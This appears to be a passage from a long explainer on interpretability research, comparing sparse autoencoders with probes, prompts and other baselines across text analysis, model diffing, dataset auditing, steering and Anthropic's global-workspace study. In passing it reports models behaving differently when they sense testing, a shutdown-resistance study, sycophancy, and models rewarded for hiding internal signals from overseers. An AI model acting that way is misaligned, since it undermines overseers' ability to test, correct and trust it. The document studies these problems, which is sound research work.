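The headlines dataset gives the fairest comparison because every method used all the training data. On the other two datasets, NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 training texts, while HypotheSAEs used more than 100,000. Movva and colleagues let these two methods cost up to 50 times as much as their own, but that was still not enough to run them on the full data. HypoGeniC was also at a disadvantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote its hypotheses, while the more capable GPT-4o wrote those of the other methods.

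The SAE's lead is smaller in predictive accuracy. Using all 20 of its hypotheses, HypotheSAEs predicted the better headline with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for NLParam. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did, but partly with hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices, which a researcher looking for new ideas would probably prefer.

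The hypotheses also added to a well-known earlier study of the speeches, which had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Counting those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. The phrase "oil companies" had marked Democrats in the earlier study. The SAE's version, that Democrats criticised oil companies, was more informative.

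This is a real win over several baselines. Peng and colleagues report that choosing entries of the original vectors, without an SAE, gave worse hypotheses. However, the method explains patterns in text, not how a network produces its outputs. Later work has developed it as a tool for social science. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the regression to let researchers control for other variables when choosing latents.

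### Comparing models by what they write

Researchers can compare two models in a similar way, by treating their answers as two sets of text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and max-pooled its SAE latents over each answer. They then looked for latents that were active in a larger share of one model's answers than of the other's. The method uses activations only from Llama, so it treats the two compared models as black boxes.

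For the baselines, a language model listed the differences between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers then summarised or clustered those differences. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than the baselines' did, and the baselines cost 2 to 8 times as much. In one comparison, Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than other leading models.

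Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the baseline and found that it did about as well as the SAE. They also show why the size of a difference is a poor measure of a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis applies to a fraction $f$ of answer pairs, and where it applies, it picks the right model with accuracy $a$. The difference in frequency is

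$$d = fa - f(1-a) = f(2a-1)$$

A hypothesis has $d = 0.1$ if it applies to 10% of pairs and is always right, or if it applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The second kind gives almost no information about which model wrote an answer. Kempf and colleagues therefore report $f$ and $a$ separately, on 500 prompts that neither method had used to form its hypotheses.

In the researchers' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group. The researchers drop a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. They also improved the SAE method by giving the third model the user's prompt along with the answer. They tried both methods on three pairs of models.

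| Models compared | Both methods found | Only the language model found | Only the SAE found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers, invented facts | Talk of aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma-2-9B before and after training to assume that the user is female | Shorter, less detailed answers | Invented facts | Odd patterns at the end of the text |
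| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the newer version | – | More mathematical notation in the newer version |

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and other language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting. The baseline's hypotheses were more general. For example, the baseline described the newer Gemini as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method pointed to more vertical bars and hyphens. The SAE method also missed that the retrained Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496. No single word marks a short answer, so a method that looks for active latents can easily overlook a change in length.

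Neither method found Gemma's assumption about the user's gender, because it never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to Gemma's own activations might have revealed it. Internal tools did help Cywiński and colleagues, who created this model, but their auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender. A crosscoder does use the activations of both models, learning a single dictionary for them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this approach from a model and its fine-tuned copy to models with different designs.

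Kempf and colleagues' result weakens the claim that SAEs find better differences, but not the claim that they use less compute. The third model processes each answer only once, however many models the researcher compares, whereas the baseline must process the answers again for every comparison.

Jiang and colleagues also report a test that Kempf and colleagues didn't repeat. They hid ten unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, and searched for pairs of unrelated concepts that occurred together. For latents $i$ and $j$, active in fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the texts and both active in a fraction $p_{ij}$, the standard measure is

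$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\left(p_{ij}/(p_i\,p_j)\right)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

The co-occurrence score is 0 if two latents are independent and 1 if they are always active together, even if that happens in only ten texts. The researchers kept pairs with high scores and dissimilar labels, which removes obvious pairs like "dog" and "pet". This search found the hidden patterns, while a language model that read all the texts at once and listed correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. A stronger baseline would have the language model note the features of each text and a program count the pairs, because counting suits this task better than reading.

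### Finding flaws in a dataset

A flaw in a training set is often an unknown concept too, like the one that the question-mark latent exposed in Google DeepMind's data on harmful requests. Without the SAE, Smith and colleagues might have learned by reading the data that only the harmless prompts contained questions, but they aren't sure that linear probes would have shown it. They also point out that the SAE doesn't have to come from the model under study, so an SAE for a small model can expose a flaw before anyone trains a detector on a large one. But counting the tokens in each group should also have shown the difference in question marks.

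Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human writing. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but its label was about statistical or numerical data, which didn't explain why. They looked at text that activated the latent and saw mainly full stops and other punctuation. They then counted the last token of every example and found that AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human ones in a space. Their probes read only the last token, so a probe could do well without learning anything about writing style.

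A linear probe has no label, but researchers can inspect it in much the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. For each distinct token $t$ that occurred at least ten times, they averaged the probe's scores:

$$\bar s_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j:\,t_j=t} (w\cdot x_j + b)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of times the token occurs, $x_j$ is the activation at position $j$, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. Most of the ten highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, including full stops after brackets and quotation marks. The letter "Q" came third. Someone who saw this list would have good reason to check how the examples ended.

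However, the researchers already knew about the full stops when they tried this, which makes clues easier to recognise. A fairer test would plant flaws in several datasets, then give one group of people SAE latents and another group the probe's strongest tokens.

SAEs have practical advantages over linear probes. Published SAEs often come with labels and examples, and their latents can separate flaws in a dataset that a probe would combine into one score. For instance, one latent had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three datasets about news topics, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was tracking text length. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses latents to find signs of AI-written text and reports that the latents make strong classifiers. But a sign that is reliable in one dataset, as full stops were, may come from how somebody prepared the data.

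### A latent that disagreed with the labels

The CoLA dataset contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical text but had an AUROC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were errors in the labels. For example, the dataset counts "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. A linear probe flagged the same sentence, so either method could have raised suspicion about the labels.

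To check, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. They then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority's judgements. Overall, the single latent, a probe with 128 latents and the linear probe were about equally accurate. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was the most accurate, and the linear probe was much less accurate than both SAE methods.

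The latent's win on the mislabelled sentences must have been offset by lower accuracy than the linear probe on the correctly labelled ones, since the two methods were about equal overall. For example, a classifier that copied every label would score 75%, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. A classifier that got 80% of the correctly labelled sentences and 60% of the mislabelled ones right would also score 75%. The latent was no better at judging grammar overall, but its mistakes were less like those in the labels, which makes it useful for finding sentences to recheck.

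The language models' judgements are also questionable. The models and the latent both marked "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical, but the sentence is correct despite its unusual word order. Some of the latent's success may therefore come from marking unusual phrasing as ungrammatical, as the language models do.

### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

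Internal methods have also beaten simple baselines at controlling models, where people usually know what they want to change. Kantamneni and colleagues list a few SAE successes from 2024, including one that removed bias from a classifier. They note that each study covered a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour.

A software company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many unexpected inputs, without using regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text). To address this, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Sieve*, trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B's activations on Python code and related instructions. They used the latents to detect when the model was using a regular expression and to steer it away.

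According to Marks, who had led the first auditing game, the company had already tried better prompts and having a second model rewrite the answers, and had given up on both. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues also compared the SAE with directions from linear probes trained on examples they had chosen. Kantamneni and colleagues call the result a win for SAEs when labelled data is scarce. Marks said that, if true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem encountered in practice.

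The probe directions are a good baseline because they allow the same kind of detection and steering without an SAE. The prompting baseline is weaker, since the company's failed attempts were not a controlled comparison. A better prompting baseline would check the model's output every hundred tokens or so and, if it contained a regular expression, go back, insert a comment such as "Don't use regex here" and let the model continue. The company had not put the SAE method into production when the researchers published their results.

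Smith and colleagues consider the setting niche, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture. The method also doesn't explain why the model writes regular expressions. It uses latents to switch steering on and to set its direction, so its success counts in favour of the SAE's dictionary but not of a mechanistic explanation of the behaviour.

### Reducing bias in hiring decisions

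Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which job applicants to interview. In earlier, simpler tests, instructions not to discriminate had seemed to remove racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The instructions then often failed, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

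The researchers then used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the activations of open models that corresponded to race and gender. They set the activations to a neutral value along those directions while the models ran. This kept the differences below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, with little effect on the models' general performance.

Anti-bias prompts are the right baseline because an employer would probably try them first. An employer could also remove names from applications, but a college or club can reveal the same information. The winning method was white-box but not very mechanistic. It needed labelled examples and a direction for each attribute, but not an SAE or an explanation of how the model reached its decisions.

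Editing the activations beats prompting here because it removes much of the information about race, whereas an instruction to ignore race leaves that information in place and works only if the model follows it. This advantage doesn't depend on discovering new concepts, since race and gender are also known ones.

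## What does losing to a baseline show about understanding?

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions without explaining how the models made them, and a linear probe can detect harmful requests without explaining how a model recognises them. A method can evidently be useful without providing understanding. It is less clear whether a method can provide understanding and still lose to a baseline. The argument that it can't, or at least that nobody should believe it does, has three premises:

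1. Someone who understands the mechanism behind a behaviour can predict or control the behaviour better than someone who doesn't, at least in some situations.
2. The tests gave the method a fair chance to show such a gain.
3. The method showed no gain.

If all three are true, the claim that the method provides understanding is unsupported. The claim could still be true, because no set of tests covers every situation in which understanding might help.

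### Does understanding have to improve prediction?

Sharkey and colleagues accept something close to the first premise, since they tie understanding to being able to use knowledge of a mechanism. Two of those 29 researchers, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, also worked on the harmful-requests study by Smith and colleagues, so the standard comes from people who develop these methods as well as from their critics.

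The words "at least in some situations" matter because a true explanation of a network can tie with a baseline on ordinary inputs and do better only when something changes. Similarly, someone who understands the physics of a coin toss still calls it correctly half the time, like everyone else. Her knowledge helps only if she can measure the toss or if somebody bends the coin.

Good prediction doesn't require an explanation. A falling barometer reliably signals a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Linear probes and prompts are like the barometer in this respect. When an SAE loses to a linear probe, the loss shows only that the task didn't require the SAE, because the probe doesn't offer a competing explanation.

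But if the understanding SAEs provide never helps on any task, it is hard to distinguish from a plausible story. So the defense of SAEs depends mostly on whether researchers looked for a gain on the right tasks.

### Did the tests give SAEs a fair chance?

The linear probe was already almost perfect on the harmful-requests task, which left the SAE probes almost no room to do better. Their distinctly worse performance is still evidence of a failure. In a public exchange after the results came out, Nanda wrote that he would have been happy with a slightly lower score, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

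Another complaint is that the linear probe had an unfair advantage because it learned the concept from labelled examples, whereas the SAE's dictionary existed before anyone chose the task. But the SAE probe used the same labels to choose and weight its latents, so the advantage was smaller than it seems. Still, a test with plentiful labels can't measure how useful an SAE is when there are none.

It is also unclear whether even a perfect SAE, one whose latents exactly match the concepts the model uses, should have beaten the linear probe. Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn into noise, which predicts the labels only in the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold for all data of the same kind as the training examples but fail elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. SAE probes with several latents were almost perfect on new examples of the same kind,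 so noise wasn't the problem. They must have relied more on spurious correlations than the linear probe did, and the researchers list four possible reasons.

| Possible reason for the loss | Could it affect a perfect SAE? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Yes | SAEs may be a poor tool for this task even if they describe the model correctly |
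| The SAE learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | No | Better training might help |
| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions | No | Better training might help |
| The dictionary represents spurious patterns as well as it represents the true signal | Yes | Someone would have to remove the misleading latents |

Smith and colleagues guess that a mixture of the four reasons is responsible. Two of them could apply even to an SAE that describes the model perfectly, so losing to the baseline doesn't by itself show that the SAE described the model wrongly.

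Samuel Marks made a similar objection in the public exchange. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that may be false however good the SAE is. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and remove the ones that shouldn't matter.

Marks and his colleagues used this approach on a classifier that was meant to recognise people's professions from short biographies but relied on their gender. They removed the gender latents without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which a linear probe for gender would have needed. Deleting certain tokens from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expects interpretability to help when nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted concept.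 For example, it may be hard to find cases that show whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks its user believes.

Another participant doubted that this problem would arise often in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. That doubt seems reasonable for biographies. It is weaker for a model that may be telling people what they want to hear, because the people who write the labels could share the user's mistake.

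### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

The third premise, that the method showed no gain, is true of most detection and steering tests but not of every task. SAEs did well at generating hypotheses about large collections of text. Smith and colleagues knew of early results of this kind, and of possible successes in removing concepts from image generators, but still decided to stop prioritizing fundamental research on SAEs.

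Their own experiment wasn't enough to persuade them. They also considered other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge, and reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat baselines. A simple calculation shows how such evidence accumulates. Suppose a method that provides real understanding would beat the baseline on 40% of tasks, and a method that provides none would do so by luck on 5%. Each loss then multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by

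$$\frac{1-0.40}{1-0.05} \approx 0.63$$

A starting probability of 50% would fall to 39% after one loss and to 14% after four. On a saturated task, neither method could win, so the factor would be 1 and failing to win would not change the probability.

The calculation assumes the losses are independent, which they weren't. Several of the studies used published SAEs for the same family of Gemma models, so a flaw in those SAEs could have caused more than one failure. Smith and colleagues admit they found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much to conclude from such results. SAEs may succeed because the task was carefully chosen, or fail because it never suited them.

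Their decision was also more limited than its reputation suggests. They kept SAEs as a tool and thought they were promising for investigating mysterious failures. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but didn't call for everyone to stop working on them. They asked researchers who continued that work to study why SAEs fail on practical tasks, instead of only improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. A team can reasonably move its effort elsewhere on evidence too weak to prove that SAEs provide no understanding.

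Marks thought some of the evidence counted against interpretability in general, not only SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs activations badly, only SAEs look worse. But if a linear probe is good enough for a task, he argued, interpretability in general looks less necessary, because a probe used only as a classifier doesn't help anyone understand the model. Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so losing to a probe still counts against SAEs if the reason for building them is usefulness. They disagreed less about the results than about what people had hoped for. Marks had always treated SAEs as a rough way to group activations, but he agreed that the results were more disappointing for researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts.

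### Blaming the tool or waiting for the science

A method can perform badly even if the theory behind it is true. SAEs rest on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, and the linear probe's success supports that idea for harmful intent, since a single direction separated the harmful requests almost perfectly. The results do count against the stronger claim that SAE latents are the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues give other reasons to doubt this claim, including that a latent's weaker activations often don't fit its label.

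Interpretability is also a young science, and its benefits may arrive late. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that some have arrived already. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualising what a network had learned to design a state-of-the-art image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which help transformers continue repeated patterns, led to better versions of a competing type of network. These successes are a reason to keep studying networks' internals, but neither involved SAEs, and they don't justify assuming that any particular method will eventually work.

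Moshkovitz and colleagues think research on explanations is unlikely to develop its foundations later, as deep learning did, where working methods came long before any theory of them. Deep learning's predictions kept improving, which was a clear sign of progress, and research on explanations has no equivalent. They had a language model classify 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. It judged that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% tested explanations on people. Among the practitioners they surveyed, 44% said explanations had helped significantly, but the same share said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

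They recommend that every paper make a claim that some experiment could refute. This answers the plea for patience better than a deadline would, since a method can be years from practical use and still make predictions that can be tested. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, and they exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding. Under that exemption, a scientific claim doesn't have to outperform prompting, but it must still be testable.

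### Winning doesn't prove the mechanism either

Neither beating a baseline nor losing to one settles whether an explanation is correct. An edit can have its intended effect for reasons unrelated to the explanation that inspired it. For example, Farrell and colleagues could make the original Gemma-2B fail biology questions just as well with random directions as with the directions of relevant latents.

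*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a blog post, argues that comparisons with black-box baselines make this problem worse because researchers will keep whatever passes the comparison, whether or not it produced any understanding. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related danger that a method can exploit the quirks of a test. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it should now lie would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss lies that come without them.

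Google DeepMind partly avoids the problem by asking for different evidence depending on the contribution. It asks researchers who propose a method to compare it with baselines on a useful task, and those who claim to understand something to derive a non-obvious prediction from their explanation and test it. Such a prediction is most informative when the best rival explanation predicts something else.

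Suppose a shop's chatbot decides whether to grant refunds. After studying its activations, researchers claim that it works out how many days ago the customer bought the item, and approves the refund if the answer is 30 or fewer. A behavioural surrogate, fitted to 2,000 past decisions, predicts approval whenever the customer attaches a receipt. Most recent buyers still have their receipts, so the explanation and the surrogate usually make the same prediction. Let $d$ be the share of requests on which they disagree, and $e$ the share of those disagreements on which the explanation is right. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the explanation's lead in accuracy is

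$$de - d(1-e) = d(2e-1)$$

If the explanation and the baseline disagree on 4% of ordinary requests and the explanation is right in three quarters of those cases, its overall accuracy is only 2 percentage points higher. A test with 200 ordinary requests would contain about eight disagreements, and the explanation might be right in six of them. A fair coin would land heads at least six times in eight tosses about 14% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence. The researchers therefore write 200 new requests on which the two predictions differ.

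| Request | Explanation predicts | Surrogate predicts | Chatbot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 10 days ago, no receipt | Approval | Refusal | Approves 88 of 100 |
| Bought 50 days ago, receipt attached | Refusal | Approval | Refuses 62 of 100 |

The explanation is right 150 times out of 200, about seven standard errors more than guessing would achieve. It is also clearly incomplete, because the chatbot approved 38 old purchases with receipts. An overall accuracy score would not have shown either fact.

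If the researchers refit the surrogate to the new decisions, it may learn the 30-day rule and match the explanation's predictions on every request. The explanation would then differ from the surrogate only in its claim about the inside of the network, which new requests can't test. Suppose the researchers say that a certain direction at layer 12 represents the number of days, while a sceptic thinks it only makes the chatbot less likely to approve requests. If the researchers edit the activation in a way that should change 10 days to 50, both accounts predict a refusal, so a refusal wouldn't show which is right. But the researchers can make the same edit and ask the chatbot when the customer bought the item. The answer should be 50 days ago if the direction represents the number of days, and still 10 if it only affects approval.

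Rajamanoharan and Nanda's study of shutdown resistance worked similarly, because the two explanations, a wish to survive and confusion about the instructions, led to different predictions about what the model would do once the instructions were clear.

### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six orientations in the field. The two differ in how much of a network researchers should try to understand and which results count as progress.

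Google DeepMind researchers set out the pragmatic position in December 2025. They were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made towards reverse-engineering whole networks, and found that most techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps. They advise choosing a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. A task qualifies only if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

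Google DeepMind's main example is still the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. The steering raised the model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests from 0% to about 8%. The researchers didn't need a complete account of the model to discover that their tests had stopped working.

Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the pursuit of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), as his personal opinion. He compares pragmatic work to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. A baseline comparison on today's models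 can't measure a benefit that appears only when the models change.

Gao still supports measuring how good explanations are. To test an explanation of what activates a feature, researchers can replace the feature's real activations with ones simulated from the explanation and check whether the model performs as well as before. To test a circuit, they can disable or scramble everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and check whether the behaviour persists. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them stricter over time.

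Gao points to progress on circuits. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple language behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the model's other main components. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so by training new models designed to have few connections. Gao guesses that the approach can extend to existing models, which is the harder problem and the one most people care about.

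His tests compare the explained model with the original, not with a prompt or a linear probe. A high score would be good evidence that an explanation is accurate, while beating a prompt is not. But a high score would not show whether anyone could do something new with the explanation.

A commenter on Gao's post argued that the goal is unattainable because no one can keep all the details of a large model in mind. Even answering one question reliably would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network interferes. Another commenter argued that the pragmatic approach is also limited, because developers who use an internal signal to correct a model also reward the model for hiding that signal. Deeper understanding might help them fix the cause instead.

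The two sides disagree less than their names suggest. Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and members of its team disagree about how much of the field should do it. It advises researchers who follow their curiosity to stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and check whether they can demonstrate anything. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. This is a fair point to some extent against requiring a practical application, but much less so against requiring a correct prediction, which both of them could supply.

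### A global workspace in Claude

A recent claim from Anthropic illustrates these standards. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, automatic processes, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that language models have something with a similar function. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares it to the part of our mental activity that we can describe, control and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

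They looked for directions that make a model likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token. The model strongly uses only about 25 of these directions at any moment, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this the J-space.

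The logit lens is a natural baseline for the tool because it needs no such averaging. Gurnee and colleagues report that it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers. They found the tuned lens, another alternative, less useful because it tends to jump ahead to the model's final answer. The new tool therefore improves on a simple method that already worked fairly well.

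The claim about a workspace needs a different baseline, because other directions might affect the model just as much. To check, the researchers found a vector for each concept without using their tool and split it into a J-space part and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another using each part alone.

| Test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-space part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to name the item it is thinking of, the model ranks the substitute in its top five | 59% | 5% |
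| On a question with an unspoken intermediate step, the model gives the answer for the substitute | 61% | 28% |

The J-space part of each vector was much smaller than the remainder, and in the naming test the researchers scaled both edits to the same size. In the test with an intermediate step, the success rate for editing the remainder fell from 28% to 6% when they held the relevant J-space values fixed.

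The naming result partly follows from the method, since the researchers chose J-space directions for their effect on words. The other test is more informative. In one example, the model had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name was the answer. The researchers also checked whether the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8". Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests the model used the animal to find the number.

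Their experiment with foreign-language passages comes closest to a test that could distinguish between rival accounts. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. Two simpler accounts of that direction predict different results from the workspace account.

| What the direction does | Asked for the language | Asked for the country's currency before the euro | Asked to continue the passage |
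|---|---|---|---|
| Only makes the model say the word | French | Not the franc | Writes Spanish |
| Tells every process which language the text is in | French | Franc | Writes French |
| Serves report and reasoning, but not automatic processing | French | Franc | Writes Spanish |
| Observed result | French | Franc | Writes Spanish |

Across eight passages, answers that required naming or reasoning about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation was largely unaffected. This contrast is better evidence for the proposed division of labour than a high success rate on any one task would be.

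The model might still have continued in Spanish by copying from the passage, since the researchers made the swap at the tokens of the question. It could also have used the passage when it named the currency, but its answer matched the swap instead. Still, copying matters more for continuing a text than for answering a question about it, so it explains at least part of the difference between the two results. Making the same swap throughout the passage would be a stricter test.

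The word "workspace" also implies more than a set of directions with broad effects. In their invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, list its other predictions. A stimulus should enter the workspace suddenly and completely once it is strong enough, and thoughts should compete for a small amount of space. In further analyses that Anthropic ran while they were writing, the model's later layers quickly settled on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence, as the theory predicts. Holding a concept in mind made the model only moderately worse at arithmetic, and the J-space seemed to hold about six separate ideas, compared with three or four in human working memory.

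Gurnee and colleagues present experiments supporting the claim that a small set of directions matters much more for reporting and flexible reasoning than for routine processing. They don't make the broader claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. Outsiders can test the narrower claim on models with public weights, and Nanda's contribution to the same commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on one such model.
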